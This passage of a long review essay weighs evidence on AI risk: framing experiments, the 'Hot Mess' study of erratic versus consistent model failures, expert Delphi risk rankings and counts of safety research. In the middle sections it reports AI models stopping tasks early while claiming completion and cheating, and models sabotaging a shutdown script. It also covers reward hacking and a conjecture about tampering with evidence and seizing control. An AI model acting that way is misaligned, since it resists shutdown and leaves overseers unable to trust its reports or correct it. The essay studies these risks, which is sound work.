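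Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak result to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and responding more to dangers that resemble their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Internet search data is consistent with the last one. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement about the danger in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The public showed more interest in a harm that had already happened than in warnings of extinction, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the distraction claim.

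### Arms races, weapons and accidents

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers use the arms-race framing, citing competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, argued in 2025 that the United States should beat China through innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. Experiments provide only modest evidence that such arguments change what the public wants.

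In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an American survey from the late 2010s, randomly chosen groups each read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third raised the same risk but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's benefit. Participants then said whether they supported more investment in military AI and cooperation with China, even if America lost some of its advantage by cooperating.

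Neither the official's appeal to national advantage nor the Hawking article detectably changed either answer. The Musk article reduced support for military investment, by 27 percent according to the researchers, but didn't clearly increase support for cooperation. Three articles and two questions gave six chances to find an effect. If none of the articles had any influence and the tests were independent, at least one test would still pass the usual significance threshold about a quarter of the time, so the single positive result is suggestive at best.

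The experiment also could not measure the effect that critics care about most, that of presenting AI as an arms race in the first place. Everyone, including people who saw no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the researchers could only compare arguments about what to do in a race. Many participants didn't regard cooperation and military investment as alternatives. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment.

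*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a clearer effect, though on a different question. In its experiment, internet users in China became more willing to share their data after being reminded of the two countries' technological conflict. This is relevant to the complaint about ordinary failures, because people seem ready to give up privacy, a present concern, when they think about national rivalry. But people who say in a survey that they would share their data may not support weaker privacy laws.

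*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes another experiment, which tested how imagining being president of the United States when China achieves an AI breakthrough affects people's predictions of cooperation between the two countries. But the experiment had only 42 participants, all from one online community. With about 21 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, far larger than most framing effects.

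Polls give some idea of how Americans respond to the argument that safety rules would help China, but a poll without a comparison group can't isolate the effect of its wording. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stronger design, in which people in seven countries saw hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation whatever AI was being used for. They also preferred international rules to national ones, which suggests that they weren't preoccupied with national advantage.

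A message can change support for regulation when it concerns an effect that people can picture. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) presented 2,142 Americans with positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental impact. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Framing can therefore change opinions about AI, so the weak results for arms-race messages need another explanation. People may already have heard the argument about China so often that one more article adds little.

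Direct experiments on nuclear and accident framings of AI seem to be scarce. Polls sometimes include a nuclear comparison without testing its effect. The 2023 statement by scientists and executives called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70 percent of American voters agreed with this statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither figure shows how many would have agreed without the mention of nuclear war. For the accident framing, the closest evidence is still Goddard's experiment on road crashes, in which describing the road led readers to favour changing it.

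### From survey answers to budgets

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who read for a few minutes and answered in the same session. An AI safety grantmaker may read about one kind of danger for ten years, among colleagues who chose the field because of it. Over that time, the grantmaker could become more fixed on that danger, or grow bored with it and look for something neglected. An experiment with five headlines can't show which would happen, or how legislators divide their time.

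Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters give an issue low priority, as they do with AI, officials and organised interests largely decide policy. If they are right, steady public concern about biased software would not guarantee funding to fix it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with that claim, because an agenda can omit a harm that most voters still care about.

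The mechanics and doctors are better evidence about professionals, and their results show how an institution could overlook a danger even if everyone there remained concerned about it. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports of AI incidents a year, on a form with three named causes and a box for "other". In 47 cases the real cause isn't one of the three. If the reviewers behaved like the students with the first shortened tree, they would put only 14 of these under "other" and assign the remaining 33 to the named causes. The agency would then spend its money on the named causes. When it revised the form the next year, it would see little reason in its own figures to add the missing ones.

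An agency could test for this by giving half of its reviewers a short form and half a longer one, then having both groups classify the same incidents. A year later it could compare which faults each group had recommended fixing. A foundation could similarly vary the categories on its grant applications. These trials would take longer than an online survey but needn't cost much, since both organizations have to design their forms anyway.

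## Experiments on whether models fail consistently or erratically

If an AI system is steadily pursuing a wrong goal, it should fail in much the same direction each time it gets the same task. Under the accident model, its mistakes should be more scattered. Researchers can test these predictions by running one system on the same task many times and comparing its failures.

Consistent failure doesn't establish that a model has a steady goal, even though erratic failure counts against one. The software that shut off the Mars Polar Lander's engines would presumably have done the same after any similar jolt, but it had no goal of crashing the lander.

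### How the measure works

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed a method from statistics. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so 0 means the model makes the same error every time and 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

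The calculation is easiest with squared error. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Any wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it differs from the right one by 1 in two places. A model that picks each of the three wrong options equally often has an average answer of (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so its squared bias is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3. The remaining 2/3 is variance, which is a third of the error.

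| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among the three wrong options | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evenly among all four options | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Right 9 times in 10, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A model that spreads its answers over every wrong option still scores only 1/3, because it consistently avoids the right one. The most accurate model in the table has the highest score, which is possible because the ratio describes the make-up of the errors, not their number.

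For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automated tests each finished program passed. For these tasks, the measure is roughly the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on log probabilities, and they report similar patterns with squared error.

### What the experiments found

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, tested at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They answered difficult science questions from a test called GPQA and 5,700 general-knowledge questions from another called MMLU. They also tried to fix 500 real software problems and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

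Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, for all these models and kinds of task. When Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about disconnection, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but the effect of size on consistency varied with difficulty. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They found a similar rise in Google's Gemma 3 family on hard general-knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

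They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, here a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues treat the results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that training does reward, because a capable model might pursue those very consistently. They believe their own tasks had little of this problem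 because the right answers were clear.

Hägele and colleagues also report an older survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

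Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about superintelligence, even though the rankers didn't know the hypothesis. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that the coherence question mixed at least two ideas, having many goals and undermining one's own goals. A large company could easily do the first without the second. Another commenter argues that a person is more dangerous to other animals than a nematode worm is, even though the worm may be more coherent.

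### Criticisms of the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence does not measure whether an agent is muddled or works against itself, which is what incoherence ordinarily means. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of over 99.9 percent, although it is almost always right, and a broken program that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* replied in the comments that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence".

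The objection is substantive because the measure compares separate runs. Suppose an agent adopts a different wrong aim in each run and pursues it until the run ends. Its error-incoherence would be high, but a single month-long run might be enough for the kind of takeover that the single-optimiser picture describes. A system that behaved well whenever researchers tested it would give them no errors to analyse. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the most worrying version of that picture.

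The comparison between small and large models also has a problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the main multiple-choice version, nearly all of a model's error on a question counts as variance whenever its most common answer is right. In the paper's invented example, a model that is right 8 times out of 9 scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scores 0.125. Larger models are right more often, so their scores can rise even while their answers vary less.

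Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each model family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). The claim that larger language models become more erratic on hard questions therefore seems to result from the choice of ratio.

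The finding about longer reasoning is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, which would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio still rose.

Another worry is that questions that prompt long reasoning are simply harder, and almost anyone's mistakes vary more on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. This largely addresses the worry, but a long argument may be able to reach more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. Uncertainty may also cause a model both to reason for longer and to vary its answer.

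The experiments are therefore better evidence that failures on long tasks will vary than that long reasoning makes models erratic. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4. This drop is another reason to doubt that long reasoning itself causes erratic failures. For someone deciding whether to rerun a failed task, it is enough to predict that failures will vary.

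Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes. An agent may delete a customer's files because it lost track of an instruction from hours earlier, because it never checked whether the files were in use, or because it had all the relevant information and weighed the risk badly. Any of these could happen on some runs and not on others. A developer could distinguish them by repeating the instruction just before the risky step, and then by also requiring a check. If the agent still deletes the files after both changes, forgetfulness and missing information are poor explanations. Knowing the cause helps a developer choose a fix more than knowing the overall share of variance does.

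### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models in the study several times. Nobody seems to have repeated their measurement on the leading models of late 2026, but researchers have studied consistency in other ways.

Graham and colleagues asked each of 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times. They chose questions to which a sensible person would have a settled answer, such as whether to drive after four beers. They then used another model to group the answers to each question, separating only those that no single agent could sincerely endorse at once. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. But the questions were short and most of the models answered with their reasoning mode switched off, so the result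 is compatible with erratic failure on long tasks.

Deliberately misaligned models were much less consistent. Researchers create these by training an ordinary model on one narrow bad behavior, then study it as a stand-in for a dangerous system. A model trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Damage to its general ability may explain part of this, since the training also lowered its score on a mathematics test by 16 points. But other models trained this way contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. Researchers may therefore learn little from such models about an AI with a stable wrong goal.

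Current models are still quite inconsistent on long programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each model five attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but it also fell short at least once on 38 of them. GPT-6 Astra fell short at least once on 21 of the 36 tasks it could complete. Its scores also varied less within a task, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures don't measure what share of the error is variance.

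The trend in reliability is somewhat encouraging. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeat their successes more reliably on every benchmark it used except HealthBench. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reported that agents still often failed at tasks they could sometimes do, and that gains in reliability lagged behind gains in accuracy. Reliability is also hard to measure. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one Claude Sonnet model's score changed between runs on 25 percent of 87 tasks in one round of testing, but on 46 percent of 50 tasks from the same set in another.

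Models make both random and consistent errors even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks such as counting mugs in a picture. The best five were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. The paper also used a stricter test, which grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and required four correct attempts at each variant, or 16 correct answers per set. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this test. Their mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, because randomly distributed mistakes would have produced scores of only about 52 to 72 percent (0.96 and 0.98 to the sixteenth power).

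Some visual errors are even more consistent. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed lines through a tangled image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this. These errors are bias in the statistical sense, but they look like a flaw in perception and show no sign of a hidden goal.

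### A consistent tendency behind scattered mistakes

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, is a first-hand account of working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They also played down problems and sometimes cheated without making it clear. When the user asked directly whether the work was complete, they typically admitted that it wasn't.

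Redwood Research calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suggests that it comes from training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily tell whether it is good. On this account, the behaviour reflects a jumble of habits that did well in training rather than a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage.

Such a model's error-incoherence could be high or low, depending on what a researcher scores. Imagine ten runs of a ten-part task, in which each run skips a different part and then reports complete success. Each part is completed in nine of the ten runs, so error-incoherence for the work, calculated with squared error, is 0.9, which looks very erratic. All ten reports are false in the same way, so error-incoherence for honesty is 0. Tests that check only the finished work could therefore miss the consistent false reporting, which is more worrying than the skipped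 parts.

Redwood's account describes one user's unusual experience, largely from running agents for long periods near the limit of what they could do. Redwood acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. Results from controlled tests can look much better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates of cheating from 0 to 13.9 percent across its models, with Opus 4.5 at 0. But Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of those tasks, so it had much less reason to cheat than on work it couldn't finish.

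The behaviour is too consistent in direction to be a series of unrelated slips, but it falls well short of the long-term planning that the single-optimiser argument requires. Redwood Research conjectures that it could develop into such planning. If developers train models on longer and longer real-world tasks, the models might learn to protect the appearance of success over longer periods, by tampering with evidence and eventually by taking control from the people who judge them. Redwood Research gives about a 70 percent chance that the particular problems it describes will be much reduced within a year, but expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

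Researchers also need to check apparent motives before counting them as consistent goals. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly said that shutdown took priority over the task. The disputed incidents of 2026, covered in a later section, present the same problem outside such simple experiments.

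Scattered and consistent errors call for different safeguards. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the model that guesses evenly among four options, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.075. Averaging is less useful for agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged. It also doesn't help when all ten reports overstate success. Redwood Research found that having a second model review the work helped, but the misleading descriptions sometimes convinced the reviewer too, especially when its instructions didn't specify what kind of cheating to look for.

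Training a model to be more consistent can do harm. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that this training reduced reward hacking, which took many different forms, but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users and praising them). Sycophancy probably increased because it was already a stable habit. A developer who used such training to prevent accidents would therefore need to check which habits it had strengthened.

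## How experts rank the dangers

Researchers can't learn much from experiments on current models about which danger is most likely to cause a disaster in the next few years, so they also ask experts for their judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from a catalogue described in the next section. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

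For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a pragmatic mitigations scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

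| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
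| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

MIT FutureTech led the study. According to the notes it published with its data, experts had to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

### The leading risks, and where misalignment comes

The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, followed by misalignment. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

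| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
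| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and "false information" covers unintended errors. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their exact order means little. Their range matters more, because the presence of misuse, structural risks and a fairly ordinary failure suggests that the panel as a whole didn't favour any one framing.

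Misalignment missed the top five by average severity, yet experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than they gave false information. This can happen when a risk's possible outcomes vary widely in severity. Suppose experts divide their points for one risk equally between levels 3 and 4. Its average is 3.5, with no chance of catastrophe. Another risk with 40 points at level 2, 40 at level 4 and 20 at level 5 averages only 3.4 but has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The experts' comments fit this pattern. An AI-written summary shown to the panel in the third round described a split between those who thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and those who found it implausible with current systems.

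Misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, the risk at the top of the table. An AI that deceived its developers to seize power would fit under both, so the ranking probably understates how much the panel worried about a takeover. The top level of the scale also includes both a million deaths and human extinction, so this study can't measure the difference between them. The expected-loss argument for prioritizing a misaligned superintelligence depends on that difference.

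### How mitigations change the order

Experts rated all 24 risks as less severe under pragmatic mitigations, but they still gave five of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent. Power centralisation was at 11 percent, as was the risk of inequality and unemployment. Environmental harm and inequality had not been among the five most severe risks before mitigations. Competitive dynamics and misalignment both fell below 10 percent.

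Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think the risks that fell further are easier to reduce, work on them may already have started, or they may have had further to fall. The last reason can't explain everything, because power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell by only about two-fifths, while competitive dynamics fell by nearly three-fifths.

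The large fall for competitive dynamics is compatible with racing being as hard to stop as the structural argument implies. Much of the difficulty lies in getting rivals to make an effort, and experts were asked to assume that companies and governments were already doing so. The 7 percent is therefore an estimate of how dangerous the race would be if people restrained it, not of whether they will. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

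### What experts worry about

Saeri and colleagues separately asked every expert to choose up to three risks that most concerned them, including risks outside their own field. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent.

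Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, came 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't fully measure. The second explanation is quite plausible, because none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, dependence or a loss of independent judgement. The data are public, so somebody could test the first explanation by checking whether the 111 experts who specialise in overreliance chose it less often than the other experts did.

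This gap is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint about neglect, since specialists gave an ordinary failure more attention than its severity rating would predict. Other gaps support the complaint. Competitive dynamics was practically tied for first place in severity but wasn't among the five most common concerns. Accidental false information was also missing from those five, although deliberate disinformation came third. Experts, like other people, may find it easier to worry about harm that someone intends.

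Large companies' public statements differ much more from the severity ratings. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the largest 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed, and a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it. Even so, these documents offer little evidence that talk of runaway AI has stopped companies from paying attention to discrimination.

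### Dividing up an existential catastrophe

The Delphi experts rated each risk separately and were not asked how the risks were related, so their answers can't be combined into one overall probability. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. If they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

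An older survey avoided this problem by asking about shares. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, told researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

- one hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world;
- several influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story;
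- AIs pursue easily measured goals, as in his first story;
- developments in AI contribute to a devastating war between people;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI;
- something else happens.

The survey went to 135 people at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, while "something else" got 20 percent. Individual researchers disagreed sharply. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one person, but 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less each. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, rating their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

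The first scenario is very close to the single-optimiser picture, and 69 percent of respondents said they now considered it less likely than when they entered the field. That may partly be because they had come to expect some other catastrophe first. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although researchers considered it about as likely. This is some of the most direct evidence that one picture received disproportionate attention, and it comes from the community that critics accuse of promoting that picture. But the three scenarios involving misaligned AI had a median combined share of 50 percent, so respondents had mostly become less sure how misalignment would cause a catastrophe rather than dismissing the possibility.

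These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate ChatGPT and today's AI agents. Newer surveys usually ask for the total risk, and none seems to have asked researchers to divide existential risk among named scenarios in this way. AI Impacts, for example, reports that the median machine learning researcher appeared to give a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction from human-level AI, and lists this as evidence that doesn't point to any specific scenario.

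### Who answers the questions

Members of the Delphi panel needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists professors, government policymakers, bank staff and members of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among them. The panel was more varied than the group surveyed in 2020, but someone who had looked into AI risk and decided it wasn't worth a career would rarely qualify. Only 20 percent of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

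Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on which experts are asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey, conducted by Müller and Bostrom in 2012–2014. Philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields gave AI about a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while technical AI researchers gave it about 7 percent.

In the Delphi study, the choice of experts also affects the ranking, because a different group rated each risk. The groups consisted of 125 specialists in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. People may choose a field because it worries them, and some fields probably attract more worried people than others. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw the same list, which is a good reason to read the two rankings together.

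### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold for "catastrophic" is also low compared with the usual meaning of existential risk. One expert doubted that pragmatic mitigations could keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that would total $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic without any single disaster. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Part of that difference may come from who was asked, since specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

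This makes the headline numbers easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, and gives the definition, including the financial threshold, further down. It also presents the five risks with the highest average severity as those with the highest probabilities, which leaves out misalignment at about 17 percent. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* uses the same ratings to support a different framing, arguing that the debate has focused for too long on "science-fiction scenarios" while structural harms accumulate.

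### How the list affects the answers

In experiments with fault trees, which list the possible causes of a failure, people gave a cause more weight when the list split it in two, and they largely overlooked causes the list omitted. In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, the average for every named scenario was between 15 and 18 percent, close to the roughly 17 percent that an even split among the six options would give. Individual answers varied too much for respondents to have divided the total equally, but they might well have given war a larger share if the survey had listed nuclear war and conventional war separately.

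Splitting a risk has the opposite effect when experts can choose only three risks, because it divides the votes. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related. If they had been one category, between 22 and 44 percent of the Delphi panel would have chosen it, and it might have ranked first, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

Neither list has a category for organisational accidents, such as one caused by a developer's staff ignoring an alarm or switching off a monitor. In the Delphi study, "governance failure" refers to inadequate regulation, and "lack of capability or robustness" refers to an unreliable system. An expert who feared an accident like Three Mile Island would have had to choose one of these, or competitive dynamics if commercial pressure was to blame. In the 2020 survey, the accident would have gone under "something else". The absence of such accidents from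 both rankings is therefore not evidence that experts consider them unimportant.

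## What research, press coverage and safety rules concentrate on

Counts of papers, news reports and laws are more direct evidence than expert opinion of where researchers, journalists and legislators put their effort, although each count depends on how its compilers chose and sorted the material. These counts give some support to the complaint that ordinary failures get too little attention. But the neglect is uneven, and fear of superintelligence is only one possible explanation for it.

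### What papers on AI safety study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether research on AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two academic indexes for papers that contained a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works to find more. They discarded papers that gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 papers, tagged them with keywords and sorted them into eight types of risk.

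The largest group of the 383 papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training labels are wrong. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, covered agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included some papers on malevolent superintelligence. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the 383 dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete safeguard.

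This is good evidence that AI safety, in the broad sense of making AI systems safe, is mostly engineering. It is much weaker evidence about the community that worries about superintelligence. The search term "robust" brought in much statistical work by researchers who may never have thought about an AI takeover. The review also left out the online forums where that community publishes, and most preprints and company reports. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it can't show how research changed after that year's warnings about extinction.

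### Safety and ethics at the main conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares research on safety with research on ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and AI's present effects on society. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but weren't relevant. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6 percent matched only safety terms, 45.9 percent matched only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent matched both.

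The relatively even split suggests that existential risk has not displaced ethics at these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in ethics and fairness, which raises the ethics share. "Safety" here also includes robustness and other engineering problems, so the figures don't compare present harms with extinction.

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. Part of that figure comes from their method. They label authors by the terms in their papers and link authors who have written a paper together, so a shared safety paper both links two people and makes their labels more alike. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

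A different measure suggests a real but modest separation. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels are assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections depend on a few people, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. But that figure is still 86.4 percent with random labels, so the dependence seems to reflect the whole network more than the divide between safety and ethics.

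Co-author counts also don't explain why people work apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish radical confrontation between the two fields from disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. We would expect few joint papers if the fields were openly hostile, but also if they had peacefully divided the work.

### What companies and universities study

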